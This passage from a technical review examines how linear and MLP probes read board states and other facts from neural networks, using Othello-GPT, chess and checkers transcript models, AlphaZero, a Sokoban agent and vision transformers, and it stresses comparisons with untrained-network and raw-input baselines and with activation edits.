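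These figures are a better test of whether the probe could have learned Othello by itself. Even given the undamaged game record and plenty of examples, the MLP probe made about a fifth as many errors as the simple guess, compared with a fortieth as many when it read the trained network.

They also change how the early layers look. Brodjian and colleagues give the MLP probe's score at every stage of the trained network:

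| Stage | Embedding | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe Skill | 0.346 | 0.810 | 0.879 | 0.927 | 0.952 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.976 |

After one layer, the probe does no better than the same kind of probe on the raw moves, so all of the network's contribution measured by this probe comes from the second layer onwards.

Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT and were surprised that a linear probe could read most of the board from even a one-layer network. First-layer accuracy was similar in networks of one, four and eight layers, and was 90.8% in the largest. By the same rough conversion as before, a linear probe on the raw moves gets 89 to 92% of squares right. A one-layer network may therefore do little more than sort the moves by who played them. If so, this sorting is enough to choose legal moves about 95%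 of the time, as even a one-layer network with a single attention head did.

Probes on the token embeddings do much worse, as expected, since the vector contains only the latest move and its position in the game. With the labels black, white and empty, Nanda and colleagues got 62.2% from a linear probe and 63.4% from an MLP probe, barely more than their frequency guess of 61.8%. Their table appears to place the 90.9% for "mine" and "yours" at the embedding too, but the whole row matches Hazineh and colleagues' figures for layers 1 to 8 to within 0.1 points, so the 90.9% almost certainly belongs to layer 1.

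### Changing the board inside the network

A probe could find the board in the trained network's activations even if the network never used it. To test whether it did, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the MLP probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and then let the network continue. They made these changes at the latest move, from a middle layer onwards.

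Li and colleagues tested whether the network's predictions matched the altered board. If that board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones that were missing. They tried 1,000 boards that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot. Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the possible boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the impossible ones.

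Nanda and colleagues got the same result by adding one vector per layer, the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Recolouring a disc this way reduced the average error count from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for "this disc has just flipped", and subtracting it reduced the count from 1.69 to 0.49.

These experiments are the strongest reply to the objection that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. The researchers trained the probes on board states, never on the network's predictions. If a probe had pieced the board together from leftover traces of the moves, we would not expect edits along its directions to change the network's output in just the way the rules require. The edits also could not have worked by swapping one memorized game for another, because no sequence of legal moves leads to the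 boards in the second group.

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, went further and replaced the whole board at once. He ran the linear probe backwards to turn a board from a different game into a full set of activations, then overwrote the network's own activations with them. This destroys anything the probe does not capture, yet when he did it in the middle layers, the network still largely separated the new board's legal moves from its illegal ones. Across about 28,000 replacements, the network made the fewest errors when the activations were replaced at layers 4 and 5.

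Baldwin also shows that a probe's direction for one square can affect another. When he recoloured the disc on A1, the one on B2 changed as well, and the network then wrongly gave a low probability to a legal move. Either the network mixes its representations of the two squares, or the probe had learned to use one square as a clue to the other because their colours are correlated.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and games with altered rules. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in another almost as well as that game's own probe. In one mixture, the second game had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The two games' probe weights had a cosine similarity of 0.98 after one set was rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. Random weights rotated the same way reached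 0.68, so the baseline for this comparison is well above zero.

### Readable but not used

Probes read the board best at different layers from those where editing it works best. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits at the last two layers had no effect on the next move, even though their probes were about 99.5% accurate there. Brodjian and colleagues likewise found that edits succeeded around layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onwards. They suggest that the network assembles the board by the middle layers and then uses it to work out the legal moves, so later edits to the board come too late to affect them.

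Edits did not work at all in Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer networks, even though the board was linearly readable. This fits the comparison with raw moves, since only the one-layer networks have probe scores that the input alone can explain. A network with four layers and a single attention head behaved much like the full one.

Even the full network has other ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may suffice when few empty squares are left. But editing the network's representation of the board after move 30 still worked, reducing the average error count from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network also continues to use the board.

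Brodjian and colleagues examined the link between baselines and edits directly by changing the rules of the game. In two variants, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. Flips are rare in one of these and never happen in the other. A third variant keeps the usual rule for placing discs but has no flips. A disc's colour then depends only on its square, so every game fills in the same checkerboard pattern.

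The table gives the linear probes' scores and the result of editing one disc along the probe's direction. The Edit Index runs from −1, when the network's predictions match the original board, to +1, when they match the altered one.

| Rules | Probe on raw moves | Probe on untrained network | Probe on trained network | Edit Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.577 | 0.975 | +0.82 |
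| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.888 | 0.674 | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.581 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

In the checkerboard game, a probe reads the board perfectly from the trained network, the untrained network and the raw moves, so the perfect score is no evidence that the network learned to track colours. Editing a disc's colour also has almost no effect on the network's predictions.

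In the game with adjacent placement and no flips, the untrained network is a misleading baseline. The probe's score rises from 0.581 on the untrained network to 0.988 on the trained one, but a linear probe on the raw moves also scores 0.988. A disc in this game keeps the colour of whoever placed it, so the probe only needs information about which player made each move. That information is easy to read from the list of moves, but the untrained network's averaging largely hides it. The untrained network scores almost the same here as in standard Othello, which suggests that its probe relies mainly on which squares are filled in both games.

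Across the four games, edits work better the more the trained network's score exceeds that of the raw moves. This pattern comes from four cases with one architecture, and it has exceptions. In the game with adjacent placement and no flips, the researchers edited single discs with another method, a separate network that converts boards into activations, but only when they fitted it to one point in the game. The pattern also does not hold in their other test world, moving discs shown as one-dimensional images. In the standard version of that world, a linear probe for the discs' positions and velocities scored 0.872 on the trained network, 0.738 on an untrained one and 0.305 on the raw images, yet edits along the probe's directions failed.

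Baldwin used a different kind of control for a property he had added to the games. He generated games in which each player preferred moves near one corner of the board, and trained a network on them. Probes identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy. He then trained the same probes on a network that had learned only from ordinary random games, and they still reached 93%, because a player who favours a corner leaves more discs there. He also tried to change the preference by editing the activations. The edits sometimes changed the network's top-ranked move, but they never fully reversed the preference, and they also disturbed the board representation.

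## Chess transcripts: board squares and player strength

Unlike the Othello networks, Karvonen's chess networks read single characters, so they have to combine N, f and 3 to get a move. Even then, the move does not specify which square the knight came from. The games were played on the website Lichess by people with known ratings, so Karvonen could probe for the players' strength as well as for the board.

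Karvonen's 8-layer network has 25 million weights and his 16-layer network has 50 million. After training, 99.6% of the smaller network's moves and 99.8% of the larger network's moves were legal. Against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, the smaller network scored 46% and the larger 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games and found that by the tenth turn every one differed from all the games in the training data, so the networks were not replaying memorised games.

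The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best linear probe for each network. The strength probe classified players as weak or strong.

| Network | Squares, trained | Squares, untrained | Strength, trained | Strength, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 99.6 | 74.7 | 90.5 | 69.3 |
| 8 layers | 99.1 | 75.0 | 88.6 | 70.2 |

For board squares, training the network removes 96 to 98% of the errors a probe makes on the untrained network. In an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen called the untrained network a sanity check. It is enough to show that the scores differ, but to interpret the difference, we also need to know how a probe gets 75% of squares right on an untrained network.

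### Where the 75% comes from

Karvonen does not report the accuracy of a constant guess, but we can estimate it from later work. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, probed a different network trained on the same collection of Lichess games. Their probe was right on 97.0% of all squares, but on only 91.8% of the squares that held a piece or that the probe labeled as holding one. All of its errors were on these squares, so they make up about 3.0/8.2, or 37%, of the board. The other 63% are empty, so always guessing "empty" would be right about 63% of the time.

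The untrained network's 75% is 12 points higher, or about eight squares per board. A typical position in these games has about 24 pieces, so a predictor that gets every empty square right needs to identify only a third of the pieces to reach 75%. Unmoved pieces could easily account for that many, since edge pawns, rooks and kings often stay on their starting squares well into the game. The transcript also numbers the turns, which gives the probe a good indication of how far the game has progressed.

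Karvonen's scores for each kind of piece fit this account. They are F1 scores, which combine two shares: how many of the probe's "knight" answers are right, and how many of the actual knights it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that never finds a knight. These are the scores for the 8-layer network at layer 6, for the pieces of the player about to move:

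| The square holds | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.993 | 0.821 |
| King | 0.998 | 0.684 |
| Pawn | 0.997 | 0.641 |
| Rook | 0.986 | 0.635 |
| Queen | 0.992 | 0.569 |
| Knight | 0.991 | 0.519 |
| Bishop | 0.994 | 0.489 |

Always answering "empty" would score about 0.77 for empty squares, so the untrained network's 0.821 is only a small improvement. Among the pieces, the untrained network's scores are lowest for bishops and knights, which players usually move first and often exchange, and highest for the king, which spends most games on its starting square or the square it reaches by castling. The trained network's scores hardly differ between pieces.

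Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested the influence of starting squares more directly. They reconstructed the board from the features of sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. With features from the trained network's first layer, the reconstruction had an F1 of 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they did not. Nearly all of the 0.52 came from information about how far the game had progressed.

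They then applied the same restriction to linear probes on the sixth layer. Excluding empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares lowered the trained network's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98. On an untrained copy, the probe's F1 for the remaining pieces was 0.26. The easy squares therefore account for most of what a probe can read from the untrained network, but for almost none of its success on the trained one. This is the most informative check on the chess result because excluding them widens the gap between the two networks.

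The remaining 0.26 probably comes from common moves, such as a pawn to e4 or castling. The token counts from an untrained network reveal which squares are filled in Othello, but in chess they show only how often N, f and 3 have each occurred, and the probe would also need their order to detect that a knight moved to f3.

### Properties that follow from the board

Karvonen and colleagues also trained linear probes for facts that matter in play, such as whether the player to move can still castle or has a fork (an attack on two major pieces at once). The scores are again F1.

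| Property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| The player can still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| The player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Squares the player can move to | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| The player could give check next move | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.00 |
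| The player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A perfect score for castling or the queen is weak evidence of a board representation. Both properties are nearly always true early in the game and become less likely later, so they can largely be predicted from the move number. Castling also has its own notation in the transcript. The trained network's scores for forks and pins are much lower, which Karvonen and colleagues take as a sign that the network does not represent these properties linearly. But almost none of the 0.68 score for forks is available from the untrained network, so it is better evidence of learning than the 1.00 for the queen.

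The last row shows a weakness of the untrained baseline. The rise from 0.00 to 1.00 does not show that the trained network works out whether the king is under attack. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign at the end of the move, as in Bxc3+, so a simple rule applied to the transcript would also score close to 1. The untrained network scores 0 because it averages that one character with hundreds of others. Since checks are rare, a probe that cannot find the sign does best by always answering "no", which gives an F1 of 0.

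### Deleting a piece from the network's board

To test whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, Karvonen removed a piece from that representation. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the transcript unchanged. He then sampled five moves from the network and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece.

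| Network | Legal on the edited board | Legal on the original board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The last column shows that the edit does more than make the network less likely to move that pawn, which alone would make most of its moves legal on the edited board. Of the 16-layer network's moves, 92.0% are legal on the edited board and only 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% are legal only on the edited board. An example is a queen moving to the square that the pawn had occupied. Without the edit, at most 0.1% of moves could be legal only on the edited board. This test is still less demanding than the Othello edits, which required the network to match the complete set of legal moves on the new board.

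The edits are also imprecise. Deleting the c2 pawn made the probes' readings of the other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each move, he found one that gave legal moves about 98% of the time, so some of the failures come from using the same strength for every move.

Editing a single layer of the 8-layer network worked best at layer 5, where 85.5% of moves were legal. At layer 8 only 42.5% were legal, about the same as with no edit. Late edits failed in Othello too, which is relevant to a result that seems to contradict Karvonen's. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks and concluded that in most of them the board read by a probe has no causal role in predicting the next move. They set up opponents that tried to provoke illegal moves, including one that always chose the legal move that most increased the probe's error. Against the network trained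 to predict the next token of Lichess games, this opponent provoked an illegal move in about 6% of games, while an opponent that moved at random did so in 11%. When the network made an illegal move against the error-increasing opponent, the move was legal on the probe's board in only 19% of cases. In the rest, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the move.

Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, where a network may no longer be using the board state. Their results show that a network can still make an illegal move when the probe decodes the board correctly from that layer. They do not contradict Karvonen's results from editing the middle layers.

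### Player strength

The moves determine the board but not a player's rating, so even an ideal predictor of ratings would make mistakes. Nobody knows how many, so a probe's score can't be compared with the best possible one. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the available game points.

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points on the trained network and 215 on an untrained one. Most ratings were between 1550 and 1900, so even a predictor that ignores the moves will not be far off.

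The average error of a constant guess depends heavily on the spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve centred on 1725, with half of them between 1550 and 1900, their standard deviation is about 260, and always guessing 1725 gives an average error of about 207 points. The untrained network would be no better than this guess. If 60% of the ratings were in that range, the guess would be off by only 166 points on average, and even the trained network would barely beat it. Karvonen does not give the error of a constant guess, so the 150-point error is hard to interpret.

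For this reason he changed the task to classifying players as rated below 1550 or above 2050, leaving out everyone in between. This produced the accuracies of about 90% and 70% given earlier. The wide gap between the groups makes the task easier for any predictor, so the 90% does not apply to typical players, most of whom are in the excluded range.

It is also unclear how much of the untrained network's 70% accuracy reflects information about player strength. If the two groups were the same size, a constant guess would be right 50% of the time, and the untrained network would carry a good deal of information about strength. But it might carry none if weak players made up 70% of the examples, because always guessing "weak" would then be right 70% of the time. The larger group cannot have made up much more than 70% of the examples, since a probe can always learn to give the more common answer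 and would then have scored higher.

If the untrained network does carry such information, it must come from simple features of the transcript. Karvonen did not test which ones, but there are several candidates:

- **Openings.** Strong and weak players tend to choose different first moves, and early tokens carry extra weight in an untrained network's deeper layers.
- **Types of move.** Captures, checks and castling each have their own characters, so a count of characters shows roughly how often they have occurred.
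- **Length.** The network cannot see how long a game will last, but a game has to reach turn 25 to be included. The number of characters used by then also depends on the kinds of moves played.

A probe trained directly on these features would show how much of the trained network's 90% they can explain. Without that probe, the 20-point margin shows that training made strength easier to read, but not whether the network judges the quality of the moves or has only become better at recognising openings. Karvonen found that the strength probe classed 99.4% of games that began with 20 random moves as weak play. This is expected under either explanation, because random moves are bad and also look nothing like a strong player's opening.

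On the untrained networks, the strength probes became more accurate in deeper layers. Karvonen called this peculiar and did not explain it. Two possible causes are the extra weight on early moves and the additional combinations of characters that deeper random layers supply, but nobody cited here has tested either. On the trained networks, the strength probe was most accurate at the final layer. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates strength in parallel with the board and uses the estimate at the end to choose a move. Since accuracy rises with depth even in random networks, the rise alone is poor evidence for this.

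His edits are better evidence. He subtracted the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from those in 2,000 games by strong players, and added the difference to the network's activations. On boards that began with 20 random moves, this raised the 16-layer network's score against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. A vector taken from the probe's weights raised it to 42.2%. From the normal starting position the gain was small, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the vector reduced the score to 11.9%. A random disturbance is unlikely to more than double the network's score, so the direction affects how well the network plays. The reduction alone would prove little, since many disturbances make a network play worse. The direction may still represent something broader than a rating, such as whether the game so far looks like normal chess.

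### Checkers, poker and Rubik's cubes

Researchers have since trained similar networks on other games, but not all of them included a baseline. Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, did. They trained networks on the characters of 22,607 human games of checkers and probed the 32 squares that pieces can occupy, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". These are the linear probes' accuracies, in per cent:

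| Network | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, human games | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| 8 layers, random games | 73.8 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| 8 layers, untrained | 74.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 75.7 |
| 1 layer, human games | 72.6 | | | | | | | |
| 1 layer, untrained | 76.1 | | | | | | | |

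The best probes on the trained networks score 11 to 12 points higher than the probe on the untrained network and remove a little under half of its errors, far fewer than in chess. In the one-layer network, training made the board harder to read. The network trained on random games produced very few legal moves, yet its best probe score is slightly higher than that of the network trained on human games, whose moves were almost all legal. A probe score in this range is therefore weak evidence of whether a network can follow the rules. Joshi and colleagues did not edit the activations, and they call their evidence a weak signal.

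The untrained scores rise slightly with depth here, as they did for player strength in chess, whereas in Othello linear probes did worse in deeper random layers. This may be because the chess and checkers networks, unlike the Othello networks, read characters, so the first random layer supplies only character counts and later layers may have more to add. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two kinds of token in the same game.

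In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on about two million computer-generated poker hands. They report no control that probes an untrained network or the raw input. Linear probes identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs, with about 80% accuracy, and MLP probes, which have a hidden layer, reached 98%. The cards in the input fully determine the rank, and the scores were already high at the earliest layer probed, so the MLP probe may have mostly worked out the rank itself from the cards. The probe's predictions of the chance of winning, which also depends on cards the player cannot see, had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values. This result also has no baseline, although the visible cards alone must predict part of the chance of winning.

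Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, probed networks that solve Rubik's cubes, also without an untrained or input-only control. Networks that also learned to predict the colours on the cube had higher probe scores than those trained only to predict moves, and edits to their activations worked more often. The move-only networks had the lowest scores, 39% for the small cube and 56% for the standard one, compared with the 17% expected from guessing among six colours. Copying from the input can also beat guessing, because the input begins with the colour of every square on the scrambled cube. One turn of a standard cube leaves 34 of its 54 squares where they were, so copying the starting colours would still be at least 63% right after the first move.

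## Networks that are shown the state: game agents and vision models

The Othello and chess networks in the last two sections had to infer the board from a list of moves, but other networks receive it directly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, takes as input twelve 8 × 8 grids of zeros and ones, one for each kind of piece on each side, plus the seven previous positions and a few counters. One of the grid entries is 1 if the player has a knight on e4 and 0 otherwise. Because a linear probe can read the whole board perfectly from the raw input, finding the board in such a network's activations is no evidence that the network learned anything.

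McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that a layer's output can contain no more information about any fact than its input does. They compare this with a picture whose pixels someone has scrambled reversibly. All the information is still there, but it is much harder to use. Training can, however, change how easily a simple probe reads the state, or something computed from it, such as a threat of checkmate.

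The two natural baselines for a probe of a trained network are the raw input and an untrained network, but both can be too low. An untrained network's random weights may obscure information in the input, as they did in Othello. The raw input often gives the probe fewer numbers to combine than a layer of the network does. AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers, while each of its layers has 16,384 activations.

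### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes for 116 chess concepts of their own and for the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation function, which scores a position on factors such as material, king safety and threats. For numerical concepts, they fitted each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for all 20 layers and for copies of the network saved over a million training steps, the earliest of which are close to an untrained network.

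Probes could read the simplest facts without the network being trained. They could predict one player's material from the raw input and from every layer at every point in training. But for Stockfish's total score, their R² was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and exceeded 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards. A second training run gave similar results.

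However, the baselines in this study are probably too low. The difference between the two players' material became predictable only after training, although it is a linear function of the input: a weighted count of pieces, with one player's pieces counted as negative. An unrestricted linear probe on the raw board could therefore score 1.

The probes of McGrath and colleagues could not compute the difference in material exactly from the input. An exact count needs hundreds of weights, one for each kind of piece on each square, and their probes were trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A single player's material may have been easier to predict because it falls as the game goes on, so a few inputs, such as the move counter, predict much of it. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the trained network encodes the difference in a small number of activations. Material is a large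 part of Stockfish's total score, so the penalty probably lowers the baseline for that score too.

Threats are a better test because a weighted count of pieces cannot express them. Whether the opponent could give checkmate next move depends on how the pieces, the king and its escape squares are arranged. Probes for this threat became more accurate from layer to layer throughout the trained network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network itself performs at least one move of lookahead, apart from AlphaZero's search procedure.

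Some of the rise in readability with depth would occur in any network with this architecture. Each of AlphaZero's convolutions combines only neighbouring squares, so it takes several layers to connect a bishop with a distant piece that it attacks. In well-trained networks, however, the scores for threats overall and for material imbalance peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. The network may use these quantities and then discard them, or encode them in a way that a linear probe cannot read.

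A probe can also predict a concept well while reading something different. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where it favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen, often during a queen exchange. The probe seems to have relied on the possible capture without allowing for Black's reply.

### Plans in Sokoban

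McGrath and colleagues did not edit the activations, so their probes show only correlations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes, an input baseline and activation edits to study an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

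The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves do, and solves 97.3% of new levels. Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers per square, and updates them three times before every move. The input has seven numbers per square, which indicate whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target and so on.

The agent's input contains the current board, so Bush and colleagues probed for the agent's future behaviour. For each square, one probe predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted which direction the agent would next step onto it from. The possible answers were the four directions and "never". Each probe read the activations either at that square alone or in the 3 × 3 patch around it. The baseline was the same kind of probe on the raw board.

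The table gives the average F1 over the five answers, calculated from the F1 that Bush and colleagues report for each answer.

| Target | Probe reads | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | 1 square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box pushes | 9 squares | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Agent's steps | 1 square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's steps | 9 squares | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

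The one-square baseline is hardly better than a constant guess. The probe is given only the contents of one square, which is little information, and it predicted "never" almost everywhere. Always predicting "never" would score about 0.18 or 0.19, by a rough calculation from the published scores. With nine squares, the raw-board score doubles, while the scores on the agent's activations rise only slightly. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent stores its plan for each square at the corresponding position in its layers.

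But the comparison is still uneven. The network passes information between squares, so the activations at one position can depend on the whole board, while the baseline uses at most nine squares. Bush and colleagues also tried patches of 25 and 49 squares, which again helped the baseline more than the probes on the agent. An untrained agent would also pass information between squares, so probing one would show how much of the gap is due to training.

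Bush and colleagues probed copies of the agent saved during the first fifth of training, and the probes' scores rose over that period. But each copy plays differently, so the probes had to predict different behaviour each time. A cleaner test would be to run the trained agent's games through an untrained network and keep the same labels.

Two other experiments partly make up for this. In the first, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra updates. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over these updates. Since the board did not change while the agent waited, the improvement must come from the network's computation, not the input.

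In the second, they edited the plan in levels they had built with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar length.

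| Edit | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, so a success rate of 56% is weaker evidence than it looks. The other figures are well above those for random vectors. As in Othello, the layer where the probe is most accurate is not always the best one to edit. In a second agent, which had nine layers, edits to a box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe was somewhat more accurate at layer 8.

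Bush and colleagues also used a baseline to test whether the agent plans by storing a list of timed moves, such as "left in two steps, up in three". They trained probes on all 2,048 activations of a layer to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead, and trained baseline probes to do the same from the entire raw board. The probes on the agent did only slightly better, and Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent does not plan this way. Without the baseline, the accuracy of these probes might have looked like evidence that it does.

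### Object positions in drawn scenes

A picture contains the state, but no single pixel gives the position of a horse. To test how readable such positions are, Kutluozen and colleagues used SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes that a program draws from lists of numbers. Each scene contains four people and two animals. The program draws 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West, using the same layouts for both. The probes predict the 12 coordinates that place the six figures.

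They probed six vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The DINO models learned from unlabelled images, DeiT from labelled ones, and CLIP from images with captions.

The next table gives each model's scores as trained / untrained. Reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the coordinates explains. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true coordinates when a probe trained on one style is tested on the other.

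| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

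Training raises forward R² in all six, but the untrained networks already reach about half the trained score or more. In the DINOv3 family, the gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.25 to 0.17 as the probe's input vector grows from 384 to 768 to 1,024 numbers. We would expect this from the theory of random features, although the models differ in more than vector length.

The size of the gap also depends on how the probe is fitted. When Kutluozen and colleagues used the same penalty on large weights for every network, the untrained base-size DINOv3 scored 0.33 and the trained one scored 0.88. When they chose the penalty separately for each network by cross-validation, the scores rose to 0.66 and 0.91, so more than half of the original gap of 0.55 came from the penalty. The activations of untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less variance, so a probe needed larger weights to read them, which the fixed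 penalty discouraged.

### When the pixels beat the network

Kutluozen and colleagues also probed the images directly, after shrinking them to 32 × 32 pixels. They used SVG-World and three standard datasets of single-object images (dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D), for which the probes predict properties such as the object's position, size or colour. The table compares these scores with those of the base-size DINOv3.

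| Images | Forward: pixels | Forward: untrained | Forward: trained | Reverse: pixels | Reverse: untrained | Reverse: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| dSprites | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

On three of the four sets, a linear probe reads the scene better from the pixels than from the trained network. The pixels have an advantage, because the shrunken pictures have 3,072 numbers and the network's vector has only 768. The trained network's 0.91 on SVG-World shows that this smaller vector keeps much of what a random network of the same size loses, but it still doesn't show that training made the positions easier to read than they were in the input. MPI3D is the only set where training makes the facts clearly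 more readable than they are in either baseline.

The reverse scores on SVG-World, which measure the share of variance that follows the positions, also need to be compared with the score for raw pixels. The pixels score 0.17, about the same as the trained CLIP and the large DINOv3. The trained networks score roughly 7 to 11 times as high as the untrained ones, and Kutluozen and colleagues take this as evidence that training adds structure aligned with the positions. But a random network reduces the share found in the picture, and a trained network's share is similar to the picture's or somewhat larger.

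The ranking reverses on the other three sets, where the untrained DINOv3 has the higher reverse R². When pictures show one object on a plain background, the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation between them. As Kutluozen and colleagues note, an untrained network whose features stay close to its input can therefore score well. The result also depends on how the properties are encoded. On 3D Shapes, the untrained network leads by 0.56 when hues are encoded as points on a circle, but trails by 0.08 when every property, including hue, is encoded as a step along a line.

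Transfer between styles is better evidence of training, at least for five of the six transformers. A probe on an untrained network usually learns something specific to one style, while a probe on a trained network finds directions that still work to some extent in the other. CLIP is an exception, with almost the same score before and after training. So is ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, whose untrained version transferred *better* than the trained one, by 0.46 to 0.27. (Kutluozen and colleagues leave it out of their totals because its untrained version lacks the usual calibration of its normalisation layers.)

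The transfer scores are also modest in absolute terms. Correlation ignores errors of scale, which are large here because the two styles produce activations of different sizes. After Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the predictions to fit the new style, the trained base-size DINOv3 had an R² of 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 without training. Most of what the probe reads within a style is therefore specific to that style. Kutluozen and colleagues did not test transfer from raw pixels, which would show whether the trained network transfers better than its input.

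On an earlier set of images, each showing a single cartoon face, probes on the untrained DINOv3 read the position and size of the face and the colour of the skin as well as probes on the trained one, with an R² above 0.85. But for eye colour and the shape and placement of the eyes and mouth, R² was at most 0.23 and mostly close to zero for the untrained network, compared with 0.67 to 0.99 for the trained one. This fits the account of averaging in untrained transformers, because a large face changes the average of all the patches a good deal, while an eye hardly affects it.

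### Which facts need training

Training matters least for facts that change a large part of the input in a simple way, such as a player's material or the position of a big face. It matters more for small details and for facts that take several steps to compute, such as a threatened checkmate or the route of a box. Random features would produce roughly this ordering.

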